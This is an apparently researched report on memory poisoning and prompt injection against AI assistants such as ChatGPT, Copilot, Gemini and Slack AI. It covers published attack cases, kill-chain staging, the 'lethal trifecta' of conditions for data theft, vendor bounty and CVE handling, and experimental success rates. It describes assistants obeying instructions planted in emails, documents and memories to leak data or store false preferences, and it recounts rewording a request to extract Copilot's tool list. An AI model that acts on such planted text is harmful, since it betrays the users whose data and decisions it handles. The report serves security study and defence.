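One reason to think the threat is overstated is that researchers publicised these methods for nearly three years, in some of the world's most widely used software, and no confirmed theft through a poisoned memory followed. Vendors often repaired a flaw before the details came out, which left criminals little time to copy it. An attacker who wants an employee's password can also send an ordinary phishing email, which is simpler than getting a model to save a note and act on it weeks later. The clearest attempts to change assistants' memories came from marketing departments.

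However, memory poisoning is unusually hard for a victim to recognise, as in the invented case of Priya and the caterer. Even the Instagram thefts, in which attackers changed passwords and defaced well-known accounts, went on from about 17 April until Meta discovered them on 31 May. The public then learned how many people were affected from a breach notice Meta filed with Maine's attorney general. A skewed recommendation exposes no personal data, so it would probably never lead to such a notice. A company that traced a bad decision to a poisoned assistant would also have little to gain from announcing it.

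The lack of known victims is therefore better evidence against some kinds of attack than others. Large-scale theft tends to become public because criminals use the passwords they steal or sell what they have taken, as they reportedly did with the Instagram accounts. Stealing data from thousands of companies through their assistants' memories before 2026 would probably have left a public trace. But a false preference planted in one purchasing manager's assistant could easily have gone unnoticed, as could an attack on a single person of the kind Rehberger described in 2024.

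Microsoft could reduce this uncertainty for its own assistant. It can see which customers clicked links like those in its study, and it stores Microsoft 365 Copilot's memories in their mailboxes. With the customers' consent, it could check how many of those clicks were followed by a new memory praising the company behind the link.

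## What do the reported cases have in common?

Brodt and colleagues compared 36 published studies and incidents, dated from February 2023 to January 2026 and mostly demonstrations by researchers. They argue that planted prompts have come to work like malware, and they call such prompts "promptware". For each case, they recorded which of seven stages the attack included. They adapted the stages from the "kill chain", a model of network intrusions that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011:

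1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the context window.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or its vendor's instructions forbid, usually through a jailbreak.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out which files, tools and services it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text outlasts the conversation, either in content the assistant retrieves or in its own memory.
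5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. Action on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or a program running on the victim's computer.

An attack can skip or merge stages, although command and control requires persistence. Brodt and colleagues offer the model as an aid to thinking and say the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp.

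The totals in the paper don't all agree. The abstract says that at least 21 cases had four or more stages, the introduction says at least 15, and the summary by period adds up to 22. The text gives both five and six as the number of 2024 cases with persistence. A recount from the paper's case-by-case table gives these figures:

| Period | Cases | Persistence | Command and control | Lateral movement | Four or more stages |
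|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 17 | 2 | 11 | 22 |

No case had more than five stages, and only one included reconnaissance.

All 36 cases include initial access and an action on the objective, and 33 also include privilege escalation, so most have at least three stages. The attack persisted, spread or did both in all 22 cases with four or more stages, and in no others. A high stage count is therefore a poor measure of how difficult an attack was.

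### Why the number of stages rose

The average case had 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 after that. Brodt and colleagues see this as a steady increase, but most of it came between 2023 and 2024.

The 2023 figure rests on three cases. Of all 36 cases, 14 have fewer than four stages. If someone drew three of the 36 at random, the chance that all three would come from those 14 is

$$\frac{\binom{14}{3}}{\binom{36}{3}} = \frac{364}{7140} \approx 0.05.$$

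The 5% chance depends on how Brodt and colleagues coded a single paper. They counted three stages in the 2023 study by Greshake and colleagues, based on its attacks on Bing Chat. The study also describes remote control of the model, an attack that persists in memory, and one that spreads by email. If those count, one of the three 2023 cases had at least four stages, and the chance of drawing no more than one such case rises to 29%.

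One reason to leave those experiments out is that Brodt and colleagues set out to describe attacks on real products, while Greshake and colleagues ran the experiments separately, on an application they had built themselves. But the 36 cases include others whose targets Brodt and colleagues list only as "email assistants", a "GenAI-powered app" and multi-agent systems.

The later increase, from 7 of 12 cases in 2024 to 15 of 21 in 2025, is even weaker evidence. If the 22 longer attacks were distributed at random among these 33 cases, 2024 would have seven or fewer about 35% of the time.

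These cases are not a random sample. Brodt and colleagues call them "prominent" and give no rule for choosing them. Johann Rehberger reported 12 of the 36. Eight date from August 2025, when he published a report every day. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine cases with five stages. He looks for ways attacks can spread and persist, so his work is likely to produce high stage counts.

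Changes in the products explain more of the rise in reported cases than changes in the attackers. ChatGPT had no saved memories to poison before February 2024. Seven of the 21 latest cases involved coding assistants, and none of the earlier ones did.

The coding also exaggerates the change. An attack that arrives by email counts as persistent because the email stays in the mailbox. The web-page attacks on Bing Chat count as having no persistence, even though a hostile page also stays online and an assistant may open it again. As researchers moved from web search to workplace mail, their attacks were therefore coded with an extra stage, even if the attacks did nothing new. If text waiting in a mailbox or shared file did not count as a stage, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 7 to 5 in 2024 and from 15 to 12 afterwards.

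Researchers became more skilful, but the number of stages in their attacks hardly reflects this. EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack both have four stages, although EchoLeak got past four separate safeguards and the Slack AI attack needed only one message in a public channel.

### The eight workplace cases

Brodt and colleagues label eight of the cases "Enterprise". Two of them do not appear earlier in this report. In January 2026, Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, and PromptArmor published an attack on Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking and document service.

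| Case | How the text arrived | Where it persisted | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Message in a public channel | Retrieved content | A link the user clicked |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Email | Retrieved content | A link the user clicked |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Retrieved content | An image request |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Web form | Retrieved content | An image request |
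| GeminiJack, 2025 | Document, invitation or email | Retrieved content | An image request |
| ZombieAgent, 2026 | Email or file | The assistant's own memory | Web addresses that ChatGPT opened |
| Reprompt, 2026 | Link containing a prompt | The current session only | Repeated requests to the attacker's server |
| Notion AI, 2026 | Uploaded document | Nowhere | An edit saved before the user approved it |

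Five of the eight attacks persisted in retrieved content, and only one, ZombieAgent, persisted in the assistant's own memory. Most of the published attacks on workplace products were therefore not memory poisoning in the narrow sense.

The one-in-eight figure depends on labels and dates, though. ZombieAgent was an attack on ChatGPT. Brodt and colleagues list two earlier attacks on ChatGPT's memory, SpAIware and the one that fetched new commands, under browsers and search, and the attack on Windsurf's memory under coding assistants. The dataset also omits the attacks on Gemini's Saved Info and on Bedrock's session summaries, although researchers published both during the period it covers.

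The 36 cases do not include the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's own memory (CVE-2026-24299), because its public record, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on 19 March 2026, about two months after the last case. Adding it would bring the count to two of nine.

In an essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues describe a hostile calendar invitation as persisting in "the long-term memory of the user's workspace". Under their paper's definitions, an invitation is retrieved content rather than memory. Someone who took the essay literally might clear the assistant's saved memories and leave the invitation in the calendar.

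### Three conditions for stealing data

All eight workplace attacks stole data, and they relied on the same three conditions. An outsider could put text where the assistant would read it. The assistant had access to material that the user could open but the outsider couldn't. The assistant, or the application displaying its answers, could send data to a destination the outsider controlled.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. Willison listed 14 products in which researchers had exploited it between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data left. These fixes are good evidence that theft needs all three conditions, because they stopped the theft even though the model could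 often still read and follow the hostile text.

The three conditions are hard to avoid because an assistant's ordinary duties create them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new mail from anyone, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. Each task creates one of the conditions, and an email assistant missing any one of them would be much less useful. Users can also combine all three by accident when they connect tools from different makers. Willison points to a GitHub connector that met all three conditions by itself, since it could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

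Having all three makes theft possible, but a given attempt may still fail. Willison writes of a "very good chance" that a model will obey a planted request. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, reports that about 2% of the distinct entries in two public competitions achieved their aim. Contestants attacked defended systems, and many entries were presumably early drafts, so 2% may understate what a patient attacker can do. Damianakis and Psounis write that practitioners use the trifecta as a working assumption that nothing about a model's behaviour makes an agent safe once it has all three.

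The workplace cases may also resemble each other partly because of what researchers choose to demonstrate. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report on false memories in ChatGPT, but changed the app once he showed a memory that leaked conversations. A researcher who wants a vendor to act therefore has good reason to demonstrate a data leak. Data theft is a listed outcome in only 12 of the other 28 cases. Outcomes in the remaining 16 include running the attacker's code, moving cryptocurrency and opening someone's windows.

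### What memory adds

Memory lets an attacker meet the three conditions at different times. Let $A_t$ mean that the assistant reads an outsider's text in session $t$, $B_t$ that it has access to private data, and $E_t$ that it can send data out. Without memory, theft requires a single session in which

$$A_t \wedge B_t \wedge E_t.$$

If the assistant can save what it reads, let $W_s$ mean that the hostile text got into its memory in an earlier session $s$. The attacker then needs only

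$$(A_s \wedge W_s) \wedge (B_t \wedge E_t), \qquad s < t,$$

provided that the memory loads in session $t$ and the model acts on it. In the SpAIware example of the hotel page and the draft contract, $s$ was Monday's session and $t$ was Thursday's.

Rules that count conditions one session at a time can miss this. Meta proposes that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". In the example above, the first session could combine untrustworthy input with a change of state, and the second could combine private data with outside communication. The contract would leak even though each session satisfied the rule.

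On a strict reading, the rule can cover this case, because Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, and a window that already contains a poisoned memory isn't fresh. But then any memory that might derive from an outsider's text would count as untrustworthy input, and that would soon include nearly all the memories of an assistant that reads mail every day. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's proposal, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The commentator guesses that it doesn't, and considers the point crucial for agents that keep notes between sessions.

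With delayed tool invocation, an assistant can read a hostile document some time before it saves anything to memory. Microsoft describes a scenario in which the message that triggers the save comes days later, in an unrelated conversation. An investigator who looked at that conversation would not find the document there.

After one successful write, the number of leaks depends on how often the victim uses the assistant before someone removes the memory. Users can delete saved memories, so Brodt and colleagues' claim that a persistent attack compromises an application "for good" is too strong for this kind of attack, though people rarely delete a memory they don't know about.

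The attacker is also harder to trace. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, point out that malicious content is usually planted in one run of a program and does harm in another. In one incident they work through, a user complains of false information in a summary written by GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that summarizes research from web pages and a collection of documents. The program's log shows the question, the research plan and the web pages it opened. From these, an analyst can rule out the web pages and suspect the document collection. But the log doesn't show which step in the program brought in the hostile document. Even after the analyst uses the log to eliminate some of the function calls in the source code, 1,518 remain that might have done so, and checking them by hand would take hours.

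Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that identified the correct call in all eight incidents they tested across five programs. It works only on programs in which the developer has fixed the sequence of steps. They left out agents in which the model selects the next step, such as searching mail or saving a memory. If an attacker edits a stored document directly, the program has no record of the edit.

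Saving a text can also give it more authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents as a ranking of the kinds of text a model reads, ordered by authority. Web pages, retrieved documents and automatically saved memories rank at the bottom, with no authority to instruct the model. But ChatGPT's saved memories and Bedrock's summaries went into the system prompt, which ranks near the top, below only the model maker's safety rules.

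Damianakis and Psounis treat memory poisoning as a new channel for familiar kinds of injection. They are probably right about how the injections are worded, since the tricks that get a model to follow instructions in an email also get it to save a note. But their classification deliberately ignores how a text reaches the model and what it is for, and memory poisoning differs from other injections in both respects.

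### Memories that leak nothing

The promotional prompts that Microsoft reported in February 2026 do not fit the trifecta well. None of them needed private data or sent any out, and they reached the assistant as the user's own message. An assistant without access to company files or outside servers could still have saved the memory and given skewed advice.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers changes of state. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as "safe", since this pair can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent in that category shouldn't be able to affect any system that matters to its user. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

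An assistant's memory is arguably such a system, because the user relies on it for later decisions. Meta says its rule does not sufficiently protect against misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta considers one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That assessment seems fair for a single wrong answer, but it is less convincing for a stored preference that biases every answer about suppliers for months, or for the planted memory in the CoSnitch case that made Copilot dismiss a real software vulnerability.

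The third condition therefore has to include any way for the attacker to benefit from the assistant's output, not just a way for data to leave. For example, a user might believe a biased recommendation and sign a contract. A list of approved domains blocks some of the leaks in the table, but it can't stop a user from acting on bad advice.

A promotional memory could also make later theft easier. Microsoft notes that many of the promoted websites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has stored such a site as authoritative may give extra weight to what strangers write there, including hostile instructions. Microsoft describes this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

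## How did vendors and standards bodies respond to the reports?

Vendors had the most trouble classifying poisoned memories that leaked no data. They generally treat the theft of a customer's email as a security flaw, but a false note about a user's preferences looks more like a wrong answer, which they usually handle by training the model. The classification could determine which team received the report, whether the researcher earned a reward, and sometimes whether the product changed.

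### Is a false memory a security flaw?

In May 2024, OpenAI closed Johann Rehberger's report about false memories in ChatGPT as "a model safety issue, not a security concern", according to the timeline on Embrace The Red. A stranger's document had changed data in the user's account without permission, which security engineers call a loss of integrity and normally count as a flaw. The case for OpenAI's label was that no data had left the chat and the user could see and delete the memories. OpenAI acted after Rehberger sent it the SpAIware demonstration in June.

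Half a year later, Tenable also had to argue that its finding about ChatGPT's memories was a security issue. It asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024, got an automatic reply directing it to Bugcrowd, and was still explaining the issue a week later.

OpenAI (2026) has since created a second bounty programme that accepts such reports. It covers abuse and safety risks that don't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability, including third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The announcement doesn't mention memory, so a researcher who planted a false memory that leaked no data would probably have to persuade OpenAI that the harm was real.

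Google treated Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory as an abuse risk. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish abuse risks, such as a method for flooding Google Maps with fake reviews, from security vulnerabilities, which they define as loopholes that need a fix. An abuse risk often comes with a feature Google wants to keep, so the company tries to prevent misuse on a large scale.

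Google, quoted by Fudzilla, said the attack was unlikely because someone had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the planted text. It also thought that memory had little effect on a session and that the attack would not scale. Google's rules partly support the low rating, because they base ratings in part on how many users are at risk and whether the victim would notice. Only paying subscribers had the feature, and Gemini displayed a notification.

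The argument that an attack is unlikely is weaker for a workplace, where people summarise outsiders' documents as part of their job. An attack on one chosen person, such as a finance director, also scores low on a test of scale, however much that person could lose. Under the rules, a report rated low on both counts earns public credit but no money.

Google later took this kind of attack more seriously. The criteria in Google (2023) covered prompt injections that change a victim's account, but only if the victim couldn't see them. The company's October 2025 bounty programme excludes prompt injection as such but covers what SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* calls "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment", which describes a planted memory fairly well. Google also merged its abuse and security rewards into one table, which offers up to $20,000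 for changing a victim's account or data through a leading product such as Gemini.

Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity scale for AI flaws so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss them in the same terms. The severity of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains. Stealing another user's data, or taking privileged actions in that user's name, is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft also lists injections that only influence the model's output, but does not rate their severity.

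A memory write could count as a privileged action, since it changes the user's stored data, or only as influence on later output. The table puts prompt injection in a category for attacks on individual requests, which doesn't fit a memory that affects hundreds of them. In practice, Microsoft accepted Rehberger's reports on Copilot's memory and told him it had fixed the flaws.

Slack and PromptArmor disagreed about whether Slack's assistant had worked as intended. PromptArmor reported the Slack AI attack on 14 August 2024 and sent more videos and screenshots the next day. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that the information requested in the first video came from a public channel, and that all workspace members can search public channels. PromptArmor quotes Slack as calling this "intended behavior".

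Slack was right that searching public channels was intended behavior, but its answer did not address the main problem, which was that an attacker could use a public message to control what Slack AI did with a developer's private message. Slack AI was also meant to search the user's private channels, and the attack worked because the results of both searches went into one context window.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) patched an issue the same day. Slack described it as phishing by someone with an account in the same workspace, possible only under "very limited and specific circumstances", and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that Slack never directly confirmed that this was PromptArmor's finding, though the date and description match. Although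 Slack rejected PromptArmor's report, the patch makes the case a flaw the vendor acknowledged rather than only a demonstration.

PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding quickly and making a real effort to understand the issue. It blamed its disagreement with Slack on how new and poorly understood prompt injection was.

### From report to fix

| Case | Reported | In between | Fixed |
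|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | June 2024 | OpenAI had blocked the image route in ChatGPT's web version in December 2023, but not in its other apps | September 2024 |
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | Slack rejected the report on 19 August, and PromptArmor published the next day | 20 August 2024 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May | May 2025 |
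| CVE-2026-24299 | 16 October 2025 | Microsoft reproduced the flaw on 12 November and received the full memory attack on 19 November | 5 March 2026 |

OpenAI fixed SpAIware about three months after the full demonstration, but Rehberger had reported the image route in April 2023, 17 months before the fix.

Microsoft was slow by industry standards to fix EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder, put the time at five months and called that "on the (very) high side". He apparently counted up to the announcement on 11 June. He attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete.

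Microsoft addressed the memory part of CVE-2026-24299 first. On 6 December 2025, it said it had fixed the attack that combined memory with data theft, 17 days after Rehberger reported it. Fixing the font route, through which the data left, took 140 days from his first report. That fix may have taken longer because the route worked in Word, Excel and other applications, as Rehberger had shown.

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's assistant Grok that still worked when the article appeared on 20 August, although xAI had known about it since June.

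### Why vendors closed the exit for data

Many of these repairs blocked the way data was leaked but did much less about the hostile text. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware, for example, still let such text write to memory. Google had made a similar choice with Gemini. According to Techzine, Rehberger had used delayed tool invocation to make Gemini find private data and leak it through an image link. Google restricted such links and, with no other known way to leak the data, took no further steps against the technique. Rehberger then used it to plant memories, which did not require sending data out.

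Vendors had good reasons to restrict outside communication first. Rehberger writes in his Embrace The Red account of the Copilot attacks that it is the only one of Willison's three conditions a vendor can realistically control. Ordinary software can refuse to load an image from an unknown server however the attacker words the email, and a tester can confirm this. Training a model to ignore hostile text offers no such guarantee. Blocking every memory that comes from a document would also frustrate users who want the assistant to remember something they have read.

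Vendors have to keep closing routes by which data can leave, because new features can open more, as Copilot's web previews did in autumn 2025. They also have to maintain their lists of approved destinations. Rehberger found Microsoft's test systems on Copilot's lists, along with entries containing employees' user names, which suggested to him that staff had added their own domains.

### How the problem got official names

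A CVE entry identifies one flaw in one product. Its purpose, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), is to let people exchange information, confident that they mean the same vulnerability. The programme was still working out its policy on AI in the run-up to the 2025 VulnCon security conference, according to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. Another set of its minutes describes a draft playbook on when to assign CVE numbers to problems such as prompt injection. The working group behind the playbook found that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models they use.

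NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same view. EchoLeak fits this view well, since Microsoft assigned the CVE to Microsoft 365 Copilot and fixed the software around the model. The view fits less well when a vendor fixes a flaw by training the model further.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry called "AI Agent Context Poisoning" (AML.T0080). It covers attempts to manipulate the text an agent's model works from in order to "persistently change the behavior" of the agent. MITRE D3FEND, a related catalogue of defences, connects attacks with defences through artifacts, which are files, messages and other digital objects. D3FEND reproduces the ATLAS entry but links no artifacts to it, so for now the entry has no matching countermeasure there.

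In its February 2026 report on the promotional "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft classified them under two ATLAS codes, AML.T0080 for the change to memory and AML.T0051 for the prompt injection that caused it. A security team can use the codes to group the buttons with SpAIware, even though marketers made the buttons and a researcher made SpAIware.

OWASP's list of risks for AI agents includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06. Its co-lead says on OWASP's site that the central question is what happens when an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. In its summary of the entry, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes the poisoning of memory, context windows and the stores that an assistant searches.

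OWASP's category is therefore wider than MITRE's. An email waiting in a mailbox could count as ASI06, but MITRE puts it under a separate technique. A count of "memory poisoning" cases would be much higher under OWASP's definition, because it could include EchoLeak, GeminiJack and the other attacks that did not involve a saved memory.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an article by David C comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing privileges the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can fix this flaw in older software, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model. He therefore advises organisations to limit the damage, and to reconsider using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

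He also compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which had a proper remedy. SQL injection attacks still peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Developers improved their habits after a decade of breaches. He warns that companies are now building language models into their products just as quickly, and prompt injection has no equivalent remedy.

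Gruss also compared EchoLeak to the software flaws of the 1990s, but was more hopeful about a fix. He told Goldman that researchers might redesign models to distinguish instructions from data better, or that developers might build mandatory safeguards into the applications. David C says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, so a future redesign could still prove Gruss right. David C's description fits the products of 2023 to 2025 better. It also explains the dispute over labels, because a model that obeys a planted email is working as its makers built it, and the security flaw lies in letting that model use the victim's privileges.

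### What a CVE entry leaves out

Microsoft is authorised to issue CVE numbers, so it writes and scores the entries for its own products. Its description of EchoLeak, reproduced by GCVE (2025), is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information. It doesn't mention email, images or the safeguards that failed. The affected-version field contains only a dash because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and customers have no version number to check.

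The standard categories also fit EchoLeak poorly. INCIBE's copy of the entry listed it under command injection. Microsoft later moved it to a broader type of injection, but both definitions refer to a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the quotation marks that SQL injection exploits. The EchoLeak email gave its instructions in ordinary sentences, with no special characters to neutralise.

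CVE-2026-24299 shows how CVE records can leave out a memory attack. MITRE's published entry describes an information disclosure and doesn't mention memory. It lists no loss of integrity, although Rehberger's attack wrote a false preference into the user's account. EchoLeak's entry lists a low loss of integrity, although that attack saved nothing. Rehberger filed five reports, and Microsoft reserved the 2026 number in January of that year, after it had declared the memory flaws fixed, so the number may cover only the font route. In that case, the attack on Copilot's memory may have no CVE entry of its own.

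Leaving out the memory also lowers the score. For a flaw whose damage stays within one component, version 3.1 of CVSS calculates

$$S = 6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr] + E$$

and rounds up to one decimal place. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. $E$ measures how easy the attack is, which for this entry comes to about 1.62. With a high loss of confidentiality and nothing else, $S$ is 5.3, as in Microsoft's entry. A high loss of integrity as well would raise it to 6.8. An equally difficult attack that planted a false memory and leaked nothing would score 3.1 if Microsoft rated the loss of integrity as low.

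The formula has no term for how long a memory lasts, so one that skews an assistant's answers for a year gets the same score as one the user deletes the next morning.

Entries for online services also give customers little to act on. Microsoft tells customers in its CoSnitch advisory that they need to do nothing, although users may still have to delete memories planted before the patch. Automatic forecasts can mislead. In November 2026, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days, gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7%. That was higher than the probability for 94% of listed flaws, although Microsoft had repaired its servers a year and a half earlier.

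### When the fix is a change in behaviour

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI systems' reliance on probability makes their flaws harder to classify, report and repair. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) also says it is unclear whether the CVE system can capture such flaws adequately. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a model has stopped following instructions in hostile documents than to check whether an app still loads images from an unknown server.

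Microsoft described the flaw as "fixed" in December 2025, but Rehberger could only guess what that meant. When he later retried his attack on the consumer version of Copilot, it blocked the document every time. He took this as a sign of added filters, but a filter that blocks one document may miss a reworded version. He had already seen rewording work when he tried to extract Copilot's system prompt. Microsoft had blocked his old trick of asking for the prompt in German, and Copilot refused a plain request to list its tools, but it gave him their names when he asked for them inside an XML file.

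Repeated testing helps only so much. Suppose an attack now works with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a tester sees it fail $n$ times in a row. The highest value of $p$ that such a result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An attack that fails 100 times in testing could still work 3% of the time. At that rate, if an attacker sent it to 100 employees whose assistants all read it, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%, assuming the attempts were independent. The test also covers only the wording the tester tried.

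OpenAI's safety bounty programme requires a third-party injection to work at least half the time. Bounty programmes need a clear threshold, partly so that staff don't spend time investigating alarming answers that a model produced by chance. A determined researcher can often improve an attack until it qualifies. But if OpenAI's training cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack would no longer qualify.

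## How often does memory poisoning succeed in experiments?

A report on a real product usually describes one working attack and doesn't show how often the attack fails. To measure success rates, researchers run assistants themselves, with invented users and mailboxes, and attack them hundreds of times. Some of the rates are very high. Pulipaka and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to save a false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. These figures cover only the saving step, and a saved memory does no harm until the assistant loads it in a later conversation and acts on it.

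### Three separate rates

Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark MemoryDojo to measure each step. As before, $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, and $c_t$ is what the system fetches from memory before session $t$.

Suppose a tool returns hostile text in session $s$. Let $W$ mean that the updated memory $M_s$ contains the text, a paraphrase of it or a fragment. For a later session $t$, let $R_t$ mean that the fetched memories $c_t$ contain it, and $B_t$ that the assistant does what the attacker wanted. The text can reach session $t$ only through memory, so

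$$P(B_t) = P(W)\; P(R_t \mid W)\; P(B_t \mid W, R_t).$$

The three factors are the chance that the system saves the poison, the chance that it recalls saved poison, and the chance that recalled poison changes what the assistant does.

In the main test, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks involving office work, travel, banking or Slack. Yang and colleagues added one hostile instruction to a tool result in the first session and then left the agent alone. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems:

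| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the poison | Later tasks for which it recalled the poison | Later tasks the poison affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Graphiti shows why a high write rate says little about harm. It saved the poison in 98.4% of runs but recalled it for only 33.4% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.2% of those:

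$$0.334 \times 0.232 \approx 0.078.$$

The recall figure already includes the runs in which Graphiti saved nothing, so multiplying it by the 98.4% write rate would count those failures twice. Treating the write rate as the risk to a later task would overstate that risk more than twelvefold. Graphiti stores a full account of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts did not include the hostile instruction.

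The last two columns measure different risks. With Letta, the poison affected 15% of later tasks but only 17% of runs. If every task had an independent 15.3% chance of going wrong, even the shortest runs, with two later tasks, would have gone wrong more often than that:

$$1 - (1 - 0.153)^2 \approx 0.28.$$

The poisoning must therefore have failed in most runs and affected task after task in a few. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the context window, which would explain this pattern.

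Yang and colleagues also tested attack wording tuned to each memory system. The share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46% with Letta and from 21% to 44% with A-MEM. Both systems had already been saving nearly all the untuned text, so the write rate alone could not have shown this increase.

### Attackers who could reach the memory directly

Two earlier studies gave the attacker more access than a stranger with an email address has. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes hostile records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base, so $P(W)$ is 1 by assumption. The records take effect when a later request contains a trigger phrase. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), a later study of email assistants, reports that the *AgentPoison* attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned.

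*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. In one test, the attacker's questions filled the memory of a medical records agent with examples that treated one patient's data as filed under another patient's number. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent could look up the second instead.

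In tests on agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's queries left a malicious record in memory. On average, the agents then produced the reasoning the attacker wanted on 76.8% of later test questions.

Torres and colleagues call both sets of assumptions impractical. That seems right for ChatGPT or Copilot, where a saved memory belongs to one user. MINJA is more realistic for an agent that serves a department or many customers from one memory store. The 2026 studies mostly cover the more common danger, where a trusted user's assistant reads a stranger's text.

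### How often do assistants save a stranger's text?

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of computer code, with a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where an agent should upload files. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, and the researchers checked whether the assistant had saved the planted memory.

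When the model itself decided what to save, attacks planted preferences in its memory at rates from 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. The rates for actions ranged from 6.5%, again for Sonnet, to 97%. Results depended heavily on the attack. An attack adapted from earlier work, which used a fake user review, planted a preference in GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time, compared with 79% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

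In some products, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and saves memories from it. With this setup, write rates fell for all six models, to 75% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Sonnet on preferences. The program received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so it could save the hostile text only if that text appeared in the answer. In a smaller test where GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, the program saved the poison 27% of the time when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model used in the main experiment.

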